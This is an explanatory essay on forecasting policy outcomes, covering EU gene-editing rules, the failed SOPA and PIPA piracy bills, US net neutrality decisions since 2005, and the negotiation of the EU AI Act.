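Newer techniques, often called gene editing, can change a plant's existing DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU had regulated the resulting plants as GMOs. Approval could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million, according to a trade release, Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). Work on new rules dates to 2021, according to the same release. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2025. The Council formally adopted it in April 2026, and Parliament approved the text without amendments on 17 June. The regulation entered into force on 16 July and will mostly apply from 2028.

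The European Union's new rules on genomic techniques divide plants into two categories. Category 1 plants, whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, will face much the same rules as ordinary crops (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). The American labelling law of 2016 uses a similar test to decide which foods count as bioengineered. Category 2 plants remain under stricter rules, and member states may still ban farmers from growing them. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

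Opponents did not see this as a compromise. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of the technology, called it the deregulation of the vast majority of "new GMOs". Supporters of the older crops gained little, because the stricter approval system still applies to plants with genes from other species and governments can still ban their cultivation. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours looser regulation, objects that the faster approval process excludes category 2 plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or kill insects. Those are the main traits of the crops that started the fight in 1996.

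In 2026, the EU exempted a new class of modified plants from its approval system. A forecaster who had predicted every January since 2004 that this would not happen that year would have been right 22 times before being wrong. The technology had changed enough for the EU to loosen its rules for the new plants without reversing its decision on the old ones.

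## The US online piracy bills of 2011 and 2012

In January 2012 the US Congress abandoned two bills against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, had introduced the Senate bill, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), on 12 May 2011. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, introduced the House bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), on 26 October. As in Europe's fight over genetically modified crops, opponents only had to prevent a decision, but both bills began with strong support from both parties.

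### What the bills would have required

American courts have little power over a site run from abroad, so the bills would have put duties on the American companies that such a site relies on. Under SOPA, a court could have ordered internet providers to block a site, search engines to stop linking to it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) explains that this went further than existing law. Since 1998, the law had required web hosts and search engines to remove specific items when a copyright owner complained, but not to search for pirated material or block whole sites.

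Site blocking was the most disputed part of the bills. After Leahy introduced an earlier version of his bill in September 2010, 87 internet engineers warned senators that it could fragment the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into numerical addresses. In December 2011, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, offered the OPEN Act as an alternative. It would have cut off a pirate site's income without blocking the site and sent complaints to a trade agency instead of the courts.

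| Who would have to act against a pirate site | SOPA | OPEN Act | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertising networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search engines | Yes | No | Only for specific items |
| Internet providers | Yes | No | No |

### Which side was stronger?

The film and music industries, Comcast, Disney and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills. Google, Facebook, Yahoo, eBay and Twitter opposed them, along with civil liberties groups and activists on the left and right. It is impossible to say exactly what each side spent because disclosure rules do not require lobbyists to report how much they spent on each issue or, according to CNNMoney's *SOPA and PIPA attract huge lobbying on both sides* (2012), whether they were for or against a bill. The available figures also measure different things.

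| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total lobbying, on all issues, by groups that lobbied on PIPA | at least $64 million | at least $12.8 million |
| Campaign money to SOPA's 32 sponsors, January 2009 to June 2011 | $1.98 million (entertainment) | $0.52 million (software and internet) |
| Biggest spender on the two bills | Comcast, over $5 million | Google, about $4 million |
| Best-known lobby, all issues, January to September 2011 | film studios' association, $1.3 million | Google, $7.1 million |
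| Industry lobbyists at the end of 2011 | 241 | 246 |

The first row comes from ThinkProgress' *CHART*, the second from MapLight, a group that tracks political money, and the third from CNNMoney. The last two rows come from Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012), which quotes Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation calling the "David and Goliath" account of the fight "mostly a myth". Drutman compares one trade association with one very large company and leaves out Comcast, the Chamber of Commerce and the studios' own lobbyists. Still, the opponents were not poor, and *INFLUENCE GAME* (Fram, 2012), an Associated Press report, described them as "Outspent but hardly outgunned".

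Even deciding who was on which side is difficult. CNNMoney's *Millions in SOPA lobbying bucks gone to waste* (2012) counts Visa and American Express as supporters, while ThinkProgress lists both as opponents. Moving them to the other side would widen the gap in the first row.

A forecaster who picked the side with the stronger lobby in late 2011 would probably have chosen the bills' supporters, who also had the longer record of winning, and would have been wrong. This is unsurprising, because the side that spent more on lobbying won on only about half of the 98 Washington issues studied.

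### How likely did passage look in late 2011?

Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) describes a bill "tipped to be a sure thing". Boing Boing, a blog, took part in the protest against the bill, and the protest's victory makes a better story if the bill had seemed certain to pass. Records from before the result also suggest that passage was likely, though less strongly. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the 2010 bill by 19 votes to 0 and approved PIPA in 2011. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, then scheduled a first vote on PIPA for 24 January 2012.

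The industry's record also encouraged confidence. Benkler and colleagues list copyright laws it had won, including three in the late 1990s and two in 2008, one of which passed the House by 381 votes to 41. But their list leaves out the proposals that failed, and they describe the decade after 1998 as a stalemate.

At most about 27% of bills approved by a committee become law, and PIPA also needed 60 senators to end debate. Wyden had already used a "hold", a senator's formal objection to bringing a bill up quickly, against both the 2010 bill and PIPA. But few bills have dozens of declared supporters and a date for a Senate vote, as PIPA did, so a forecast of about 50% would have been reasonable in December 2011. Because PIPA did not become law, a 90% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, and a forecast based only on the committee rate would have a score of 0.07.

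### January 2012

On 10 January the discussion site Reddit announced that it would black out its pages on 18 January. Over the next three days, Leahy and Smith backed away from blocking websites through the domain name system. In response to online petitions with more than 50,000 signatures, the White House said on 14 January that it did not support the bills. The Hill newspaper reported that the House had shelved SOPA until members reached a consensus.

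More than 2,000 Wikipedia volunteers took part in the decision to join the blackout. On 18 January, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites shut down for the day or covered their pages, and Google linked to a petition from its home page. Several million people phoned or emailed Congress. More than eight million used a Wikipedia tool to look up their representatives' contact details, according to Thoeny (2012).

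The news organisation ProPublica had been recording the public positions of members of both chambers. Its original tallies cover the start of 18 January and early on 19 January. Thoeny's post reproduces the count for the evening of 19 January.

| Declared position | Start of 18 January | Early 19 January | Evening of 19 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 | 63 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 | 122 |
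| Leaning no | (not yet a category) | 41 | not given |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 | not given |

On 19 January Reid told Democratic senators that they were free to vote against PIPA, and Chris Dodd, the former senator who led the film studios' association, called for a summit with internet companies, according to *SOPA* (2012), a post that evening on The Longest Now, a blog hosted by Harvard. On 20 January the Senate postponed its vote and Smith put off further work on SOPA, and neither bill was revived.

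Most of the movement in the tally came from members who had not taken a position, although people often describe it as Congress changing its mind. ProPublica found no member who announced support on 18 January, so 15 members withdrew their support that day. At least 96 of the 111 members newly opposed or leaning that way had therefore not declared a position before. Undeclared members made up 79% of Congress that morning, which left plenty of room for a large swing.

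The tally also understates the opposition in some cases. Ben Cardin, a Maryland Democrat, said he would not vote for PIPA as written, but ProPublica listed him as a supporter because he had not withdrawn as a co-sponsor.

The public count of senators' positions was not enough to predict that PIPA would fail. On the evening of 19 January 2012, 37 senators were still on record for the bills and 22 against, and opponents needed 41 votes to keep debate open. Party leaders cancelled the vote the next day anyway, because senators were moving toward opposition and because of what the leaders knew privately about the undeclared members. Support for a freeze on state AI laws also collapsed suddenly in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

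### Could a careful observer have seen it coming?

Benkler and colleagues collected 9,757 online stories and pages about the bills, dating from September 2010 to January 2012, and found that only a small group of technology sites, campaigners and bloggers paid attention until November 2011. Campaigners collected over 300,000 signatures against the 2010 bill, but the Senate committee approved it unanimously.

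The signs then came quickly:

- On 16 November campaigners held a first day of online protest. More than 160 sites and organisations published something about the bills that week, up from around 40 in each of the previous three.
- On 21 November the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had supported SOPA, reversed its position.
- Just before Christmas the House Judiciary Committee published a list of 142 organisations that backed SOPA. Reddit users organised a boycott of one of them, Go Daddy, which sells web addresses, and it dropped its support within days. By 29 December the list had 124 names.
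- On 14 January the White House declined to support the bills.

The White House statement of 14 January should have changed forecasts the most. Even without the administration's opposition, sides seeking change on the 98 Washington issues had only about a one-in-four chance of success. The White House did want action on piracy, so it was not simply defending existing law, but after its statement a forecast above 25% for either bill would have been hard to justify.

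The reversal was therefore under way before the blackout. On 18 January, during the protest, The New York Times wrote of the Senate bill that "No one expects it to get 60 votes". Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) asked whether this was premature, since ProPublica's count then showed 76 supporters and 31 opponents, but the newspaper was right. The blackout still mattered, because some of the retreat after Reddit announced it on 10 January may have been an attempt to head it off.

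By late December, a careful observer could therefore have stopped confidently forecasting passage, and by mid-January could have expected defeat. In October, predicting the scale of the protest would have required luck. Benkler and colleagues suggest reasons why the episode may not be repeated. The people most affected were unusually good at organising online, copyright did not divide the parties, and the protesters only had to stop one bill in a system with many chances to do so. Nobody has counted the online campaigns that looked just as promising and achieved nothing, so it is unclear how often signs like these precede a bill's defeat.

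### Why nobody took the middle position

The OPEN Act, which kept half of SOPA's main measures, was close to what the split-the-difference rule would predict. If existing law is 0 and SOPA is 100, the OPEN Act is at about 50. Existing law did not change, so the rule's forecast was off by 50 points, while a forecast of no change would have been exactly right.

The timing helps to explain this. In December the bills' supporters had a committee behind them and a vote on the calendar, so they had little reason to compromise. By 20 January the opponents had won without giving up anything. The compromise model predicts badly when, as here, one side prefers existing law and keeps it if talks fail. The sponsors' late offer to drop blocking through the domain name system did not save the bills, because by then opponents were calling for both to be dropped entirely.

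### What happened next

Part of SOPA became law almost nine years later. The bill would have made unauthorised streaming a felony, and in December 2020 Congress enacted a narrower version of that provision in a large year-end spending law. It applies to commercial services designed mainly to stream pirated work, not to their viewers. The same law created a small-claims board for copyright disputes worth up to $30,000, which defendants can refuse to use. Neither measure requires internet providers to block anything. A 2012 prediction that none of SOPA's ideas would ever be enacted would have been wrong, and anyone watching only for a new piracy bill would have missed the change.

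Site blocking itself stayed off the agenda until January 2025, when Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to allow it (Van der Sar, *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*). Senators released their own draft that summer. At a June 2026 hearing of a House subcommittee that Issa chairs, members of both parties supported updating copyright law to deal with online piracy (Legis1, *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms*, 2026). In September Issa introduced the American Copyright Protection Act, and Lofgren and senators from both parties introduced the DEFEND IP Act, which merges the two 2025 proposals. Lofgren and Issa had been among SOPA's leading opponents in the House.

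Both bills require a federal court order, apply only to foreign sites and let providers choose how to block. Van der Sar compares their terms in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*.

| | American Copyright Protection Act | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers covered | 100,000 or more monthly users | 50,000 or more subscribers |
| Virtual private networks, which can get round blocks | Covered | Excluded |
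| Sites that courts can block | Only limited commercial purpose besides piracy | No commercial purpose besides piracy |
| Compensation for wrongly blocked sites | Up to $250,000 | None |
| Protects providers from damages | Yes | No |

*Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Zoe Lofgren's office, attributes the failure of earlier efforts to a lack of due process, threats to free speech and overly broad powers. The new bills place duties on companies that connect users to sites, but not on search engines, which SOPA would have covered. They also differ from the OPEN Act, which dropped blocking and kept the financial measures.

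The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought SOPA, opposes both bills. Mullin (2026), writing for the group in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, argues that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Trendacosta (2026) rejects the narrower bill too in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*.

The 2012 result on site blocking still holds after nearly 15 years. The two new bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and their sponsors have not agreed on a single text, so the chance of either passing on its own by then is probably no more than 1 or 2%. The chance of a site-blocking law passing over the next several years is much higher than it was in 2013, because two of the members who led the fight against blocking now sponsor it. Congress would most likely pass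 it as part of a must-pass spending bill, as it did with the streaming law.

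## Net neutrality rules in the United States since 2005

Congress ended the piracy fight by dropping two bills, but it has played a much smaller part in net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a five-member agency, and the judges who reviewed its work made most of the decisions. The FCC has adopted binding national rules three times since 2010, none of which is in force today.

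The Congressional Research Service's *The Net Neutrality Debate* (2018) notes that politicians and lawyers don't agree on a single definition of net neutrality. They have fought over whether internet providers may block lawful sites, slow them down (throttling) or charge them for faster delivery (paid prioritisation). Cable and telephone companies such as Comcast, AT&T and Verizon opposed the FCC's rules, while consumer groups and many web companies supported them.

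### Two categories in a 1996 law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service, such as telephone service, carries a customer's data unchanged between points the customer chooses. An information service lets customers store, process or retrieve data. Only companies selling telecommunications services are common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms and accept close regulation.

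Congress did not say whether internet access is a telecommunications service or an information service. A service cannot be both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality Law* (2022), so the FCC's power to write net neutrality rules depends on which category it chooses. Supporters of the rules say internet access is a telecommunications service because a provider is a "dumb pipe" to sites that other companies run. Opponents say customers buy the ability to find and use information, which is how the law defines an information service.

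The Communications Act has no category between a telecommunications service, which is subject to common-carrier duties, and an information service, which is not, so a forecaster who expects the two sides to compromise has a problem. The FCC can soften the telecommunications classification by waiving some of those duties, and in 2015 and 2024 it waived the power to set broadband prices.

### Seven decisions in fifteen years

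| Date | Who decided | Vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2010 | FCC, Democratic majority | 3–2 | Adopted the first binding rules |
| 14 January 2014 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | 3–0 | Struck down the bans on blocking and discrimination |
| 26 February 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority | 3–2 | Classed internet access as telecommunications and adopted stronger rules |
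| 14 December 2017 | FCC, Republican majority | 3–2 | Reversed the classification and repealed the rules |
| 1 October 2019 | D.C. Circuit | 3–0 | Upheld the repeal, but by 2–1 rejected the FCC's blanket ban on state rules |
| 25 April 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority | 3–2 | Restored the 2015 classification and rules |
| 2 January 2025 | Federal appeals court in Cincinnati (Sixth Circuit) | 3–0 | Struck down the 2024 order |

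In 2010 the FCC imposed net neutrality rules while still classifying internet access as an information service. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that the FCC could not impose common-carrier duties on providers it did not classify as common carriers. The commission therefore reclassified internet access in 2015, and the same court upheld that order by 2–1 in June 2016.

The same court upheld the opposite classification in 2019, because Chevron deference still applied and both readings of the 1996 act counted as reasonable. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference two months after the FCC had restored its rules. The Sixth Circuit put the restored rules on hold before they took effect. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), it decided for itself that the best reading of the 1996 act makes internet access an information service. Judge Richard Griffin wrote that the court could now "end the FCC's vacillations".

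The Sixth Circuit's ruling against the net neutrality rules has stood so far. The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and that August the groups defending the rules decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong" (Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*).

### Predicting the votes from party control

The president appoints the FCC's members, with the Senate's consent, and chooses its chair. No more than three of the five may belong to one party, so the president's party normally has a 3–2 majority. This suggests a simple prediction, the party-control rule: the commission will adopt net neutrality rules under a Democratic president and remove them under a Republican.

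The rule correctly predicts all four FCC votes in the table. All 20 individual commissioner votes in those decisions followed party lines. A forecast of no change would have been wrong all four times. The administration's position was also one of the better predictors on the 98 Washington lobbying issues, but it was less reliable there.

The FCC first adopted voluntary net neutrality guidelines in 2005, under George W. Bush, and tried to enforce them against a provider in 2008, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The provider was Comcast, which had been slowing file-sharing traffic. Kevin Martin, the Republican chairman, voted with the two Democrats against the other two Republicans. Party control of the FCC would not have predicted that vote, and it became a dependable predictor only once the parties had taken firm sides.

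The president's party is also a poor predictor of when the FCC will act. The FCC acted on net neutrality 23 months after Barack Obama took office, 11 months after Donald Trump did and 39 months after Joe Biden did. Biden's commission was split 2–2 until September 2023 because the Senate had not confirmed a fifth member. Anyone who predicted in January 2021 that the rules would return within two years was right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

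Judges made the other three decisions in the table, and the party-control rule does not cover courts. If it were extended to predict that the president's side also wins in court, it would be right in one case out of three. Judges ruled against Democratic regulations in 2014, while Obama was president, and in January 2025, 18 days before Biden left office. They ruled mostly for Trump's commission in 2019.

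Knowing which presidents appointed the judges would not have helped much in predicting the outcomes either. Democratic presidents had appointed two of the three judges on both the 2014 and 2019 panels, and those appointees joined both rulings against the Democratic side. Republican presidents had appointed all three judges in the 2025 case, but nobody could have known in April 2024 that they would hear it, because challengers had sued in several circuits and a judicial panel picks the circuit at random.

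Legal doctrine was a better guide to the outcomes. While the Chevron doctrine was in force, the courts accepted whichever classification the FCC chose, in a 2005 Supreme Court case and again in 2016 and 2019. The FCC lost when it tried to regulate providers without reclassifying them, over Comcast in April 2010 and again in 2014. By April 2024 there were clear signs that this pattern would soon end. The Supreme Court had already heard the case in which it would overturn Chevron, and Brett Kavanaugh, by then a justice, had argued against the 2015 order as an appeals judge.

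The FCC won two of the five cases in which a court ruled on its actions (those of 2008, 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2024), which happens to match the 40% starting estimate for a contested new rule. That estimate can also be used to forecast whether a policy will last. For the 2024 rules to be in force at the end of 2026, they had to survive in court and the Democrats had to keep the White House in November 2024. A 40% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, treated as independent, give a 20% chance of both. Because the rules did not last, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.04. A forecast of 90%, made because the FCC was certain to approve the rules, would score 0.81.

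### Why Congress never settled it

Congress could have settled the dispute at any time by passing a law, and members drafted several compromises. In September 2010 Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, proposed temporary rules that would have kept the FCC from reclassifying internet access as a telecommunications service. In January 2015 Republican committee leaders offered a ban on blocking, throttling and paid prioritisation, again on condition that the FCC give up that classification. In December 2017 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned blocking and throttling, allowed paid prioritisation and overridden state laws.

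The two sides were fairly close on blocking and throttling but disagreed about who should have power over providers' future practices. Supporters of the rules wanted an agency that could respond to new practices, and providers feared that the same agency would one day set their prices. A bill listing banned practices does not give an agency the power to respond to new ones, so these drafts were less of a compromise than they looked.

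The timing was also bad, because the side in the weaker position proposed each deal. Waxman made his offer after a court had weakened the FCC and two months before an election that Republicans expected to win, and they declined. Republicans made theirs a few weeks before a Democratic commission was due to adopt everything its supporters wanted, and most Democrats declined.

Neither side needed a deal on net neutrality, because the FCC could decide the issue again if they failed to agree. If full rules are worth 100 to one side, a compromise 50 and no rules 0, and that side expects to control the FCC half the time and the courts to defer to the agency, waiting is also worth 50 on average. A compromise would offer that side only stability, and a side that expected to win the next election would do better by refusing.

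Three net neutrality measures each passed one chamber of Congress but not the other. The House voted 240–179 in April 2011 to cancel the 2010 rules, and the Senate rejected the measure 46–52. The Senate voted 52–47 in May 2018 to cancel the repeal of the 2015 rules, and the House never took it up. The House voted 232–190 in April 2019 to restore the 2015 rules, and the Senate never took up the bill. None of the three would have had the 60 Senate votes that an ordinary contested bill needs.

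### Twenty-two million comments

The FCC must invite public comments before changing its rules. The 2017 repeal drew more than 22 million, a record, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

The FCC received fake comments from both sides of the net neutrality debate. The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, paying more than $4 million to "lead generators", firms that collect people's details for marketers. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. The industry's contractors also sent half a million fake letters to Congress (CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC*, 2021). A single college student in California apparently submitted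 about 7.7 million comments against repeal (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*).

The comments, including the fake ones, did not visibly affect the result. The vote was 3–2 on party lines, as the party-control rule predicted before any comments arrived. An agency has to answer the serious arguments that commenters raise, but it does not have to follow the majority of comments, and the fake comments on the two sides roughly cancelled out. The fraud led to penalties for some of the lead generators and made the raw number of comments worthless as a measure of opinion.

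Comments may have mattered more in 2014, when the FCC was considering rules that would have let providers sell faster delivery. That June, the comedian John Oliver devoted a 13-minute television segment to the subject and urged viewers to write in. The commission eventually received nearly four million comments, and in February 2015 it adopted stricter rules. But Obama had publicly called for those stricter rules in November 2014, and it is impossible to separate his influence from the public's. Democratic control of the commission made it predictable that it would write some rules, but not which ones.

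### California fills the gap

After the 2017 repeal, several states wrote their own net neutrality rules, starting with Washington in March 2018. That September, Governor Jerry Brown signed California's SB 822, which in effect copied the federal rules the FCC had just repealed. It bans blocking, content-based throttling and paid prioritisation, and forbids providers to interfere unreasonably with what users can reach (Jones Day, *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC*, 2022).

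The Trump administration sued at once to block California's net neutrality law, and the Justice Department dropped the case in February 2021, after Biden took office (Engadget's *Federal appeals court upholds California net neutrality law*). Here party control predicted the behaviour of the Justice Department as well as the FCC. Internet providers continued their own suit and lost. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that an agency can override state law only where it has power to regulate. The FCC had given up that power by classing internet access as an information service, so it could not block California's law. The providers then dropped their challenge.

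The broadband providers' federal victory had therefore led to their defeat in California. The 2025 ruling likewise ended the federal rules but left the state laws in place.

AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps as soon as California could enforce its net neutrality law, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026). Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor and a prominent advocate of the law, argues that it works mainly through the threat of enforcement.

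The federal government has since used broadband grants as another way to attack state rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes a $42 billion fund for extending broadband. In November 2025 it added a condition that a state taking the money must not enforce net neutrality or price rules against any company that receives a share. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), the condition also covers the company's affiliates and its service anywhere in the state.

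California's share is $1.42 billion, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick calculates that the condition would run for 14 years and protect three of the state's four major home internet providers and two of the three major wireless carriers. On 2 November 2026 the state's utilities commission accepted the award, but wrote that it could not agree to neglect its legal duties and reserved the right to sue. NTIA replied that the award terms are the whole agreement (The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026)). *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported three days later that the Trump administration was giving California's objections little weight. The commission says it will not sign contracts with the companies until the disagreements are resolved, so both the funding and the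 law remain in doubt.

### Who won?

| At the end of | Federal rules | California's law | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In force | None | Supporters |
| 2014 | Mostly struck down | None | Providers |
| 2016 | In force and upheld in court | None | Supporters |
| 2019 | Repealed, with the repeal upheld | Passed, but on hold during lawsuits | Providers |
| 2022 | None | Enforceable | Providers nationally, supporters in California |
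| 2024 | Adopted, but on hold | Enforceable | Undecided |
| 2026 | Struck down | On the books, with enforcement in dispute | Providers nationally, undecided in California |

Two researchers could study this fight and record opposite results if one stopped in 2016 and the other in 2019. The four-year window that Baumgartner and colleagues used for the 98 lobbying issues would not remove the problem, because judges struck down most of the 2010 order within four years and the FCC repealed the 2015 order within four years.

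Time in force is a steadier measure of who has won. The 2010 rules applied from November 2011 to January 2014 and the 2015 rules from June 2015 to June 2018. Together they were in force for a little over five of the 21 years since the FCC's first guidelines. By this measure the providers have mostly won, although they lost three of the four FCC votes since 2010.

The party-control rule will probably predict national policy less well from now on. It predicts that the FCC would try again if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028, but the fastest change so far took 11 months from inauguration. Other appeals courts could disagree with the Sixth Circuit, but none of them would owe the FCC deference. The estimated probability that no binding national rules will be in force at the end of 2029 is at least 95%.

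## The European Union's AI Act and its delay

American net neutrality rules changed with control of the presidency, but the European Union's AI Act had to satisfy three institutions. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council unanimously adopted its opening position on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee reported in *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* that the last session took nearly 15 hours and followed one of almost 24 hours.

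Most Commission proposals become law, so it was safe to predict in 2021 that some AI law would pass, but its content and starting date were much harder to predict.

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Three public documents record what each institution wanted. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the Commission's text beside the Parliament's amendments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains the governments' changes, which the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2022) called broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a negotiating table from September 2023 that sets out the Commission, Parliament and Council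 versions. The best summary of the result is the press release on the deal, the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023).

The four disputes below are scored on the same 0 to 100 scale as the earlier EU tests. Any score between the two ends is a judgement, and anyone who assigns one after the event risks making the forecast look better than it was.

### Police use of live facial recognition

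The Commission proposed banning police from using live biometric scans to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police could still use the scans to search for victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry at least three years in prison. Except in emergencies, a judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use first. The Council kept this structure, widened the exceptions slightly and excluded national security from the Act.

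The Parliament deleted every exception and extended the ban from the police to all users. Members from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, tried and failed to change the text on biometric identification, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Deutsch (2023) wrote in *EU Parliament Votes to Limit Use of AI* that the vote would put the Parliament at odds with all 27 governments.

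On a scale with the Council's position at 0 and the Parliament's at 100, the Commission's belongs at about 10. The deal lets police use live scans, with extra safeguards, to find victims of certain crimes, to prevent genuine threats such as terrorist attacks, and to search for people suspected of the most serious crimes. This keeps the Commission's structure but tightens the conditions, so the result belongs at about 25.

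The Parliament did better on other biometric uses. It won a ban on scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build databases. It also sought a ban on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, and got it for workplaces and schools. A scale that covers only live facial recognition therefore leaves out what the Parliament may have received in return for conceding on it.

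### Duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other products. ChatGPT, the best-known product based on such a model, appeared 19 months later. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details to a later measure that would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. National governments would have the final say over that measure.

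The Parliament wrote the duties into the law. Every developer of a "foundation model" would have to assess and reduce its risks with the help of independent experts, test it, check its training data, document it and register it. Developers of generative systems would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. On a scale with the Commission's position at 0 and the Parliament's at 100, the Council's belongs at about 30, because it promised duties without specifying them.

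Companies had opposed such duties from the start. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, argued in 2022 that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a law based on the risks of particular uses. OpenAI told EU officials the same year that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk in themselves. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed a letter warning that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, also had influence with their own governments.

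In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves, and a negotiating meeting broke up over the dispute. The three then circulated a joint paper proposing codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. They needed only one more government to block the law in the Council, because blocking takes four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population, and these three represented nearly half.

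The deal created two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency duties, including documentation and a summary of training data. Developers of the largest and most capable models, called "high-impact" models, must also evaluate them, reduce their wider risks and report serious incidents. The duties are binding, as the Parliament wanted, but most of the Parliament's list applies only to the top tier, which puts the result at about 60.

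France, Germany and Italy gained a lighter regime for smaller models, partial exemptions for open-source ones, and codes of practice as a way to comply. The Parliament gained legal duties for developers and an AI Office inside the Commission to enforce them. It had proposed a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for developers of foundation models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets a higher maximum of €15 million or 3%.

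A forecaster who treated the November revolt as the Council's real position would have made a worse prediction, because moving the Council from 30 to 10 lowers the plain average of the three institutions from 43 to 37, further from the result. The ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, so the three governments had probably been bargaining, or preferred a law they disliked to no law.

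### What counts as high-risk

The Commission's proposal listed sensitive uses and classed every system on the list as high-risk. The Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament went further and covered a listed system only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A developer who saw no such risk would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object.

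The Parliament's test for high-risk systems differed most from the Commission's and gave companies the most room to avoid that classification. However, the Parliament also lengthened the list of high-risk uses, for example by adding the recommendation systems of large social media platforms. The employers' group BusinessEurope (2022) commended the Council's classification of high-risk systems but remained "gravely troubled" by the Act as a whole.

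On a scale where 0 means every listed system is covered and 100 is the Parliament's test, the Council's position belongs at about 40. The final text belongs at about 60, because its exemption is broader than the Council's and narrower than the Parliament's. Under that text, a listed system is high-risk unless it meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Developers decide for themselves whether a system meets a condition, but they must document the decision and register the system.

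### Fines

Fines need less judgement, because the positions were numbers. In each case the ceiling for a company is the higher of the two amounts.

| Breach | Commission and Council | Parliament | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30m or 6% of turnover | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% |
| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% |
| Giving authorities wrong information | €10m or 2% | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1.5% |

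Five of the six numbers in the deal are exactly halfway between the Parliament's position and the one shared by the Commission and the Council. The sixth, 7%, is the Parliament's figure. On a scale where the Commission and the Council are at 0 and the Parliament is at 100, the six numbers average 58.

The split-the-difference rule rarely does this well, but it could not have predicted every outcome. The Commission wanted fines of up to 6% for companies that trained high-risk systems on poor data, while the Council's and the Parliament's texts implied a 4% ceiling. The deal grouped this breach with breaches of ordinary duties, which carried a 3% ceiling, lower than all three opening positions. The published Act also cut the last percentage in the table from 1.5% to 1%.

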